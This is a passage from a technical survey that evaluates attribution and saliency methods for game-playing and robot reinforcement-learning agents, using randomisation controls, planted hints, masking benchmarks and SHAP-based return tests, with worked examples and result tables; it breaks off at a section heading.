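Researchers rarely know in advance which inputs a trained policy uses, so they usually have no correct answer to compare an attribution with. They can instead use two kinds of control from experimental science. For a negative control, they scramble the network's weights. This destroys what the network learned, so the attributions should change if the method explains what was learned. For a positive control, they build a case with a known cause, such as a marker that tells the agent what to do, and check whether the method identifies that cause.

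### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the best-known negative control, for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output down to the input, and recomputed the saliency map after each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks memorised the images but learned nothing about what the labels mean.

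Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests, but guided backpropagation hardly changed in the first, even when every layer was random. This method computes gradients backwards through the network but discards negative values at every ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Its crisp maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

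In the integrated gradients map, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. When signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation close to zero once the last layer was randomised. The signed and absolute rankings differ because each score is an average gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, and randomising the weights changes only the gradient.

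The same thing can happen with a lander's eight inputs. In the opening state from the first section, height is 1.41 and the next largest reading is 0.51. With a baseline of zeros, height gets the largest absolute score in about 77% of linear networks with random, normally distributed weights, even though these networks have learned nothing. Height's score is positive in only half of them. If a trained policy's attributions also put height first, that is weak evidence that the policy relies on height. Researchers could check by computing the scores for many scrambled copies of the policy.

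A method can pass the randomisation test without being faithful. For example, a program that computed exact gradients but assigned each one to the wrong pixel would pass, because its output would change greatly when the weights were scrambled.

### Atari agents with random layers

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the weight test to deep Q-networks that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods, all of which alter the screen and run the network again. Two of them have come up already: SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, here called Noise Sensitivity. The other three work as follows:

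- Occlusion Sensitivity covers a small square with one colour and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers the screen with many random masks and averages the results.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, hides combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the outputs.

For 1,000 states per game, they scrambled the network layer by layer from the output down and compared each new map with the original. They measured similarity by the rank correlation of the pixels, structural similarity, and the correlation of edge directions. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three measures. They also counted an inverted copy of a map as similar, so a method could not pass merely because the signs in its map had flipped.

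Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and RISE clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME did too on two of the measures, but its edge correlation stayed very high. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME's segments, which are the same for every version of the network and leave the same hard borders in every map.

Randomising the output layer changed Noise Sensitivity's maps little, even though that layer determines which action the agent prefers. Using black patches instead of blur made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all outputs made the maps much more dependent on the layer, so the insensitivity came from the scoring formula, not the blurring.

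A short calculation shows why. Let $\delta$ be the change that a blurred patch causes in the last hidden layer, and $w_b$ the weights from that layer to output $b$. The score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b (w_b \cdot \delta)^2$$

If the weights to $m$ outputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is $\tfrac{1}{2}m\sigma^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The map therefore still highlights every patch that disturbs the hidden layer, whether or not that matters for the agent's choice. With random weights, the change in a single output, $w_a \cdot \delta$, is as likely to be negative as positive, so it doesn't preserve the map in this way.

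None of the five methods uses gradients, so these experiments leave open how integrated gradients would fare on an agent.

Huber and colleagues also measured accuracy with an insertion test, which starts from a fully masked screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, beginning with those the map scores highest. After each step, the test records the network's output for the action the agent chose on the full screen. If the map scores the important pixels highest, the output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They ran the test with black and random-noise masks, measured both the Q-value and the advantage, and included random maps for comparison.

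No method did well on all four versions. With black masks, SARFA had the best score for the advantage in every game except Breakout. With noise masks, random maps beat all the methods for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, at least with the methods' original settings. The results for the Q-value in Pac-Man show how much depended on the colour that Occlusion Sensitivity used to cover the squares:

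| Map | Insertion test with black masks | Insertion test with noise masks |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version of the method did well on one test and worse than a random map on the other, even though Huber and colleagues had tuned each method's settings to do well on both kinds of mask. A high score therefore partly reflects a match between the colour used to produce the map and the colour used to test it. The scores also varied widely from state to state.

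### The dispute over guided backpropagation

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) argue that Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion about guided backpropagation does not apply to agents. They drew maps for A3C agents and several variants of the deep Q-network in Breakout and Seaquest. They considered plain gradients a poor debugging tool because of their noise, and judged that guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable maps for all agents.

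The maps helped Rosynski and colleagues find two coding errors in a network that had one stream for the value of the state and another for the advantages of the actions. The network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as many as a comparable network, so the errors weren't apparent from its score. But the gradients in the value stream were strong and chaotic, which they traced to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

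This is good evidence that the maps are useful for debugging, but weaker evidence against Adebayo and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation ignores a network's learned weights. They acknowledged that such maps may still depend on the network's architecture. A wrongly connected layer is a fault in the architecture, so a method could reveal it without showing what the network had learned.

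The stability of the maps does not show that they reflect what the policy learned either. Rosynski and colleagues call a highlight stable if it is visible in most frames of a video. An edge detector would meet this criterion because it would outline the submarine and the fish in every frame.

Their best evidence is a gradient map from Seaquest. The agent had learned to stay at one depth and shoot whatever appeared there, and the map highlighted a fish at that depth more than similar fish elsewhere. An edge detector would highlight similar fish equally. But a network with random weights might also respond more strongly to some parts of the screen than to others, and their list of experiments doesn't include a test of such a network.

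Rosynski and colleagues also developed G1Grad-CAM, which combines guided gradients with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions by weighting a layer's activity. In Seaquest, it gave its clearest maps for an agent that had trained for only 325 episodes, and it highlighted nothing in the same agent after 5,300 episodes. They take the early maps as a sign that the network was already learning, long before this was visible in the rewards at about 1,500 episodes. However, an untrained network might have produced similar maps.

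Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a better reason to doubt the original verdict. Each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. Even a random network may respond mainly to that digit, so correct maps for the trained and random networks could look the same. The similarity would then be due to the task, not a fault in the method. Many Atari screens also consist of a few objects on a plain background, so the same problem could affect tests on agents.

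Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map is known. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to identify the shape, if any. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from those of a random network. Plain gradients also passed this test. An edge detector would fail it, because its output depends only on the image.

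The evidence again consists of example pictures, but the design is stronger because each picture has a known answer. It shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues may therefore be right that the method works on some agents, though their experiments don't establish it. A more direct test would be to scramble an agent's layers and measure how much its guided backpropagation maps change, as Huber and colleagues did for other methods.

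### Hint pixels in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues ran a positive control on game-playing agents. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, with one bright pixel marking a strong expert agent's most likely action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy, which the agents could do using only the hints. They trained control agents the same way but with random hints, so these agents had to use the game image itself.

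After 3 million frames, all the agents played at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them. The saliency maps, however, differed clearly in all three games. The maps for the agents with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels. The control agents show that the method does not simply highlight any bright pixels at the top of the screen.

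They also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students and asked which one had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that could read the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students said that the first agent mainly used the hint pixels. Some of the others chose the ball, which was also highlighted in some frames.

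This is the most direct evidence so far that a saliency method can find a cause of a game-playing network's actions. The case was easy, though, because the hints were small, separate from everything else on the screen, and sufficient to choose an action. The agents also learned by imitation rather than from rewards. Greydanus and colleagues do not report changing a hint to a wrong action to see whether the agent would follow it. That test would have confirmed that the agents used the hints and could have shown whether they also used the ball.

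### Models with known coefficients

A simple model can serve as a positive control without any planted feature, because its coefficients show how it uses each input. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, compared attributions with the coefficients of logistic regression models. On a credit dataset with 23 features, the rank correlations were:

| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients |
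|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.291 |
| Random scores | 0.002 |

The perfect scores follow from algebra. A logistic regression outputs a probability $p$ that depends on a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients $w$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,w$$

At every input, the gradient is the list of coefficients multiplied by a single positive number. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input or along a path therefore gives the same ranking.

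The benchmark's version of integrated gradients presumably leaves out a step of the standard formula, which would explain its surprising score. The standard formula multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, that would give the same ranking as the gradient multiplied by the input, which scored only 0.291.

The benchmark uses sensitivity to each input as its correct answer, while SHAP measures contributions, so SHAP's low score does not show that it is wrong about these models. If two features in a linear model have coefficients of 2 and 1, and their values are 0.1 and 1 above average, they contribute 0.2 and 1.0 to the difference from the average output. The second feature therefore ranks first by contribution, although it has the smaller coefficient.

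A deep policy has no such list of coefficients. Its gradient can change direction from state to state, so attributions computed at a single point, along a path and over a set of noisy copies can all disagree. For their neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues instead had to change the inputs and measure the effect on the output.

Even when we know how the data were generated, an accurate model may rely on features that are merely correlated with the ones that determine the labels. An attribution that correctly reported this would then be counted as a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem in their synthetic data by making the features independent, and prove that any accurate model must then use the features that determine the labels, but this approach is seldom available for agents.

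### A fully known Atari console

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) provides a much more complex known system for testing. It is a software rebuild of the Atari 2600 console, including its processor, its 128 bytes of memory and the chip that draws the picture. Two independent versions both exactly reproduced the memory and every pixel of a reference emulator on all 64 games tested. Because the console's whole design is known, researchers can check whether an attribution to a byte of memory or a joystick input is correct.

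An ordinary emulator has no useful gradients, because it works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. Maier and colleagues therefore made a smooth version of each of these operations. Reading memory becomes a sum over all addresses, with a weight of 1 on the chosen address and 0 on the rest. A branch, where the program either continues or jumps ahead, becomes a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1.

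Suppose the program would continue at position 100 or jump to 120. If the condition for jumping holds and the gate has a sharpness of 6, its value is $\sigma(6) \approx 0.998$, where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The smooth position is then about 119.95. A real console can't run an instruction at position 119.95, so the emulator uses the following combination:

$$\text{output} = \text{soft} + \text{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$$

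Here sg, for "stop gradient", means that the program treats the bracketed difference as a constant when it computes gradients. The soft terms cancel in the output, so the program jumps to exactly 120. Maier and colleagues prove that the differentiable console always behaves exactly like the ordinary one. Its gradients, however, are surrogates that come from the smooth gate, because the ordinary console has no useful gradients.

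One test used Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon sideways. At first, the gradient of the picture with respect to the joystick input was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole-number column and a tiny change in the input does not move it to the next one. A naive attribution would therefore have wrongly shown the joystick as having no effect on the screen.

They then replaced this step with a smooth sampler that blends neighbouring columns. All the gradient for "right" now fell on the edges of the cannon. In the opposite direction, the gradient for moving the cannon right was +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and zero for "up" and "down", which matches the controls.

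The first result, like saturation, shows that a zero gradient does not mean a lack of influence. The second shows that surrogate gradients can recover a connection, but Maier and colleagues already knew that the connection existed and which step was blocking the gradient. A researcher who did not know the system's wiring might take the zero gradient to mean that there was no connection.

Maier and colleagues state that their study explains the console, not a trained policy. They do not rank attribution methods. A policy network that plays on this console would still have unknown internal workings, so the console alone cannot supply the correct attribution for the policy's actions. It could help researchers trace how an action changes the memory and the next picture. Maier and colleagues plan to extend the work to trained agents.

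### Checking a Shapley estimate against exact values

Some errors come from estimating an attribution rather than from its definition. *IMPACT-VLA*, the September 2026 study of robot policies discussed earlier, divides a task into phases and scores each input type in each phase by its Shapley contribution to success. With five phases and four input types, there are 20 phase-input blocks and over a million possible groups of them. The method samples these groups by adding the blocks one at a time in 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 runs of the task.

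The true contributions in the robot tasks are unknown, so the study checked the estimator in a simulated game small enough for a computer to evaluate every group. The game had three versions. In the first, the blocks contributed independently; in the second, early blocks affected later ones; and in the third, blocks from different phases had a joint effect. In all three versions, with 128 orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact contributions was above 0.89.

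Comparing estimated Shapley values with exact ones is a useful check on sampling error, but it does not test whether the scores are faithful to a robot policy. Both sets of values use the same definition, including the same replacement for missing inputs. If an average camera image distorts the policy's output because training included no such images, even the exact Shapley values will include that distortion.

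The study compared four replacements on the robot tasks: average values, grey images, blurred images and noise. The rank correlations between the resulting attributions ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Sampling error causes part of the disagreement, but more sampling would not remove the part caused by the replacements.

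## Masking tests and the effect on return

Masking tests require only a policy that can be run, not a planted answer. A researcher computes an attribution for one observation, overwrites the features with the highest scores, and runs the network again. If the scores are faithful, the output should change a lot, and overwriting the lowest-scoring features instead should change it little. But the network also reacts to the replacement values. A changed decision may also make no difference to how the episode ends, so some researchers mask a feature for whole episodes and compare the returns.

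### Five measures for a single decision

Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *XRL-Bench*, built a benchmark for explanations of agents around five measures:

- AIM sets the $K$ highest-scoring features to zero and records how often the agent still picks the same action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same with the $K$ lowest-scoring features. Higher is better.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the $K$ highest-scoring features and records the average size of the change in the output. Higher is better.
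- PGU does the same with the $K$ lowest-scoring features. Lower is better.
- RIS, for relative input stability, changes the input slightly and divides the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the input. It keeps the largest ratio it finds, and lower means more stable.

The first four measures combine the results for all values of $K$.

The earlier lander with two actions shows how these metrics work. It fires when $-v - 0.5h$ is positive, where $v$ is velocity and $h$ is height, so it fires at $h = 0.4$ and $v = -0.8$. For this state, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave velocity +0.8 and height −0.2, ranking velocity first. With $K = 1$, AIM sets velocity to zero. The expression then equals −0.2, so the lander waits and AIM is 0 for this state. AUM sets height to zero instead, which gives 0.8, so the lander still fires and AUM is 1. If the noise moves an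 input by 0.1 on average, PGI is 0.1 and PGU is 0.05. If the craft falls 10% faster, velocity's score also rises by 10% and height's stays the same, so the RIS ratio is 1.

The plain gradient of this lander is −1 for velocity and −0.5 for height in every state, which gives a perfect RIS of 0. Any fixed list of scores would also get 0, even if the scores were wrong, because RIS measures only how steady the scores are and not how faithful they are.

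### Gradient and perturbation methods in XRL-Bench

The benchmark has six environments. Deep Q-networks play five of them: Lunar Lander, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Flappy Bird, Breakout and Pong. The only actor-critic agent plays the sixth, Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs and 52 actions.

Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's gradients, the last two to approximate Shapley values. LIME, SARFA and perturbation saliency (Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method) change the input and run the network again. TabularSHAP, the benchmark's own method, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees.

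| Method | Lunar Lander: AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ | Dunk City Dynasty: AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 | 0.323 | 0.522 | 0.808 | 0.688 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 | 0.337 | 0.493 | 0.790 | 0.712 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 | 0.326 | 0.523 | 0.766 | 0.690 |
| LIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 | 0.215 | 0.779 | 0.954 | 0.274 |
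| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 | 0.364 | 0.687 | 0.951 | 0.680 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 | 0.361 | 0.709 | 0.952 | 0.665 |
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 | 0.214 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.662 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are more faithful than perturbation-based ones. The Lunar Lander results mostly fit this conclusion, although LIME led on PGI and PGU. Most of the Breakout results also fit it, with an AUM of 0.63 to 0.66 for the gradient-based methods, 0.39 for perturbation saliency and 0.27 for SARFA.

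The actor-critic agent is an exception. In Dunk City Dynasty, SARFA and perturbation saliency beat all three gradient-based methods on AUM, PGI and PGU and lost to them only on AIM, while LIME beat them on all four metrics. Because only one actor-critic agent was tested, the reversal could be due to the type of agent, the 520 inputs or the game. The main finding is about deep Q-networks, and it would be rash to choose a method for an actor-critic policy based on it.

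The published tables contain no random ranking, but comparing AIM with AUM provides a rough substitute. A random ranking would give equal AIM and AUM on average, because its top $K$ features would be as random a selection as its bottom $K$. A faithful ranking should have an AUM well above its AIM. In Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods had a higher AIM than AUM (0.609 and 0.511 for integrated gradients), which means that hiding the "important" features changed the action less often than hiding the "unimportant" ones. Xiong and colleagues point out that this agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. SARFA and perturbation saliency were also slightly worse than chance in Lunar Lander, and in Pong the best method's AUM was only 0.05 above its AIM.

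TabularSHAP had the best AIM in all four environments with numerical inputs and the best AUM in three. This is a little surprising, because the method does not use the network's internals. The earlier networks with a barometer and an echo sounder act identically on every recorded state, so trees that learn from recorded states and actions could not distinguish them. Either such ambiguities mattered little in these four environments, or the trees happened to resolve them correctly.

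TabularSHAP has also helped engineers find a bug in the combat game Naraka: Bladepoint. Computer-controlled fighters kept repeating a basic attack when they should have followed it with a special move. TabularSHAP attributed this mostly to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers traced the problem to a bug that failed to register the fighter as standing on the ground, and after they fixed it, the fighters learned the combination. The successful fix is better evidence that the attribution was right than a plausible chart would be, though checking the input directly might have been enough to find the bug.

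### How the mask can favour a method

Zero masking and added noise favor different attributions, even for a network simple enough to check by hand. Higher up, at $h = 1.4$ and $v = -0.5$, the two-action lander waits because $-v - 0.5h$ is −0.2. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient are both exactly right about this network, but they rank its inputs differently. Integrated gradients from zero gives height −0.7 and velocity +0.5, so height has the larger magnitude, while the plain gradient puts velocity first. Setting height to zero makes the lander fire and setting velocity to zero does not, so integrated gradients scores better on AIM and AUM. Noise has twice as much effect through velocity as through height, so the plain gradient scores better on PGI and PGU.

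The deletion test hides features in order, starting with the highest attribution score, and measures how much the output falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models, the best methods under this test depend on how it hides features. Integrated gradients, gradient multiplied by input, occlusion and RISE are the best possible methods when the test replaces features with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when it adds uniform noise. Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and the deletion ranking changed with the replacement.

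The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. A method can therefore score well by quickly bringing the images closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues also found that the standard replacements that removed information better produced images less like those the network was trained on.

XRL-Bench masked features with zeros when computing AIM and AUM. If integrated gradients used its usual baseline of zeros, the method and the test both treated zero as a missing value. Integrated gradients would then always give Lunar Lander's leg contacts an attribution of zero in flight, when their values are 0. Masking those values with zeros changes nothing, so the method would get credit on AUM for that attribution even if the policy depends on the absence of contact. A method that correctly gave the absence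 of contact a high attribution would do worse on the test.

The way the benchmark ranked features gave some methods a second advantage. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features by both signed and absolute score and kept the better result. This could only help the gradient-based methods, LIME and TabularSHAP, but it made no difference to SARFA and perturbation saliency, whose scores are all positive and therefore give the same ranking both ways. The paper doesn't separate this gain from the rest of the gap. Perturbation saliency was at a further disadvantage because it relies on blurring, which makes sense for neighbouring pixels but has no obvious meaning for a list of eight physical readings.

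How much do such choices matter? Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied this on a classifier for breast scans. They hid parts of each scan in four ways and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, with lower scores indicating more faithful maps:

| Ranking | Black patches | White patches | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
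| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

With black patches, the two best methods were barely distinguishable from random, probably because "black" here was a value far below any in the scans, so hiding any part disrupted the classifier. Attention masking, which removes a patch from the network's computation without replacing it, separated good maps from random ones much more clearly. However, it only works for transformers, and the policies in XRL-Bench are fully connected or convolutional networks.

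Poolpol and colleagues also compared maps for a single class with averages over all classes. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475. The same mismatch affects agents, because perturbation saliency adds up changes in all of a policy's outputs, while PGI and PGU measure only the output for the chosen action. This could account for some of perturbation saliency's poor results.

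### SARFA and VisionMask

SARFA was a response to this problem of explaining one action among several. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, describe a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop and traps a rook and a queen. Taking White's own queen off the board changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight the queen even though it has no part in the trap. SARFA scores a piece, or a patch of a game screen, like this:

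1. Turn the Q-values into probabilities $P$ with a softmax, remove the feature, and see how far the probability of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls: $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$, where $s'$ is the state without the feature.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the other actions so that they add up to 1, and measure how much this distribution changes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 if nothing changes. Convert it to $M = 1/(1 + D)$.
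3. Combine the two numbers by their harmonic mean, $S = 2M\Delta p/(M + \Delta p)$, which is low if either number is low.

If removing the queen lowers all Q-values by the same amount, $\Delta p$ and the score are both 0. If removing a piece cuts the chosen move's probability from 0.7 to 0.4 without changing the relative probabilities of the other moves, the score is 0.46. If it also changes those relative probabilities, with $D = 1$, the score drops to 0.375.

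That last step is debatable. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive, so SARFA gives the pawn a lower score. But someone who wants to know why Stockfish did not play that other move needs to know about the pawn.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players. The players solved 56.7% without a map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps and 40.8% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. SARFA's maps also agreed best with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Chess suits the method because removing a piece usually leaves a position that could occur in a game, whereas blacking out part of a screen usually doesn't leave an image that could. These results show that the maps are useful to people and match expert opinion, but Stockfish could still be finding the right move from other features of the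 position.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, turned the masking test into a training objective. Their method, VisionMask, is a separate network that takes the screen as input and produces one map for each action. Training favours maps that highlight a small part of the screen, where the agent chooses the action if given only that part and is undecided if given only the rest. They tested it on PPO agents in four games and on deep Q-networks in a shooting game and a driving simulator. Their "accuracy" measure is how often the agent picks the same action from the highlighted part alone.

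| Method | Super Mario Bros: accuracy ↑ | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | Driving: accuracy ↑ | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 20.4 | 67.6 | 98.1% | 19.8 | 25.8 |
| RISE | 80.5% | 18.9 | 38.0 | 82.5% | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| LIME | 78.7% | 27.0 | 30.2 | 77.8% | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 55.6 | 21.4 | 97.6% | 20.4 | 25.6 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 16.9% | 56.4 | 20.2 | 92.7% | 20.9 | 24.7 |

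VisionMask had the best accuracy and insertion score in all six environments, which should be expected because it was trained on something very close to the test. SARFA's accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 97.6% across environments, so any general verdict on it seems premature.

The choice of replacement affected the scores here as well. When Zuo and colleagues filled the hidden areas in Super Mario Bros with the game's background colour, VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5, compared with 56.9 for blur and 51.7 for black. However, black gave the best deletion score, so the two tests give different results for which version of VisionMask is more faithful.

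A learned mask also raises a doubt that a fixed formula does not. VisionMask learns to make the agent choose an action by hiding pixels, so it could in principle find a pattern of gaps that triggers the action by accident. The highlighted pixels would then not be the ones the agent relies on when it sees the full screen. The paper's counterexamples ease this worry somewhat. When Zuo and colleagues removed a highlighted carnivorous plant from the Mario screen, the agent jumped right instead of moving left, and when they removed a highlighted shark in Seaquest, it stopped firing. They chose about three images for these tests, but the changes they made were to objects in the game.

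Their stability results confirm that a stable map can be uninformative. RISE had the most stable maps in every environment, but its scores were also by far the most uniform, with almost the same value for every pixel.

### How much background data KernelSHAP needs

Continuous control tasks are closer to robotics, which usually uses actor-critic agents. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the continuous version of Lunar Lander and on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where a simulated robot must move forward as fast as possible. The agents used TD3 or TQC, two later algorithms related to DDPG.

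They explained each command with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. It picks many random groups of features. For each group, it keeps those features' actual values, fills in the others from background data, and records the resulting command. It then fits a linear model that predicts the command based on which features kept their actual values. The model's coefficients are the SHAP values, which depend on both the network and the background data.

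To find out how much background data is enough, Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes per agent and reduced the recordings to between 1 and 1,000 states, using either random sampling or k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the average of each group. They then computed SHAP values for 1,000 other states and measured how far these were from the values computed with 1,000 background states.

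The error fell as a power of the number of background states $N$. For Lunar Lander, the fitted curves were

$$\text{error} \approx 0.53\,N^{-0.53} \;\text{(sampling)}, \qquad \text{error} \approx 0.54\,N^{-0.83} \;\text{(clustering)}$$

in units of the standard deviation of the commands. With 100 states that comes to about 0.046 for sampling and 0.012 for clustering. Across the six tasks the exponents for sampling lay between −0.44 and −0.60, close to the −0.5 one expects when averaging independent draws. Clustering had smaller errors in every task, with exponents between −0.43 and −0.97. Even five background states kept the error well below the typical spread of the SHAP values themselves. Clustering takes seconds or minutes where KernelSHAP can take hours, so it is practically free.

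This result is useful when computation is limited. Like the comparison with exact Shapley values in *IMPACT-VLA*, it concerns precision, not faithfulness. Cluster centres are also averages, so they may not be possible states.

### Importance and return

Their second experiment asked whether features with high SHAP scores are the ones an agent needs to earn its return. A robot with eight motors has eight sets of SHAP values, so Engelhardt and colleagues combined them into one importance score per feature:

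$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A} \frac{1}{\sigma(a_i)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi^{(n)}_{j,i}\bigr|$$

Here $\phi^{(n)}_{j,i}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for command $i$ in state $n$, $A$ is the number of commands, $N$ is now the number of explained states, and $\sigma(a_i)$ is the standard deviation of command $i$. Dividing by $\sigma(a_i)$ stops commands with a large range from dominating.

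They then masked one feature at a time by freezing it at its average value, and ran 100 episodes. If the importance scores reflect how much the agent needs each feature, return should be lowest when the highest-scoring features are masked, so scores and return should be negatively correlated.

| Task | Agent | Inputs | Return with all inputs | Correlation of importance and return when blinded | Share of variance explained |
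|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | TD3 | 8 | 354 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Lunar Lander | TQC | 8 | 279 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | TD3 | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | TQC | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | TQC | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

In five of the six tasks, the scores are informative about what the agent needs, but they are far from reliable for any one feature. The correlations for the smaller tasks are also based on few points. With eight features, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.83 runs from roughly −0.97 to −0.3.

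Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the task where SHAP scores clearly fail to predict the effect of freezing an input. Freezing any of its eleven inputs ruined the return, whatever the input's score. In videos of episodes from several tasks, where a low-scoring feature turned out to be vital, the robot had fallen over or drifted into a state in which the simulator ends the episode. The videos suggest that SHAP scores miss the importance of these features because they measure how much a feature moves the commands on average. A small error at the wrong moment hardly changes that average but can still topple the robot.

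Engelhardt and colleagues also trained new Hopper agents, each without one of the inputs. For eight of the eleven inputs, these agents had returns of around 3,000 or more, though none matched the original. So most of the inputs are replaceable, but the original agent had not learned to do without them. As with the retrained cloud-management agent, only the tests on the original agent are evidence of which inputs its policy uses.

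Freezing several inputs that were each harmless to freeze alone often led to a complete breakdown, as one would expect if the inputs can stand in for one another. Testing one feature at a time will miss this effect. *IMPACT-VLA* reports results consistent with this for robots that take in images and language. A ranking based on removing one block of input at a time did nearly as well as the Shapley ranking when the test deleted the top blocks (0.78 against 0.81), but scored 0.017 against 0.104 when the test kept only the top blocks.

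An average return can also hide differences between episodes. When Engelhardt and colleagues froze the input for the angle of the front segment in Swimmer, a jointed robot that moves by swinging its segments, some episodes went very well and others came to a standstill, so the average described neither kind. The agent still received the speed at which the front segment was turning, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent could not tell from it which end the segment had reached.

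Freezing an input gives the agent a false reading. If a lander's altimeter is stuck at the average height, the agent receives a wrong height for most of the flight, alongside a velocity and position that contradict it. The agent may crash because it lacks the correct height or because it acts on the wrong one, and a lower return is not enough to distinguish these causes.

The paper ends with a warning about plotting SHAP values over time. In Swimmer, the sideways velocity of the front had a large positive score for one motor until about step 10, then a large negative one. The sign changed because the motor command switched from positive to negative, and the scores have to add up to the command minus its average. The feature made a large contribution in the direction of the command throughout, so the sign change did not mean that its role had suddenly changed.

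### Matching rewards instead of actions

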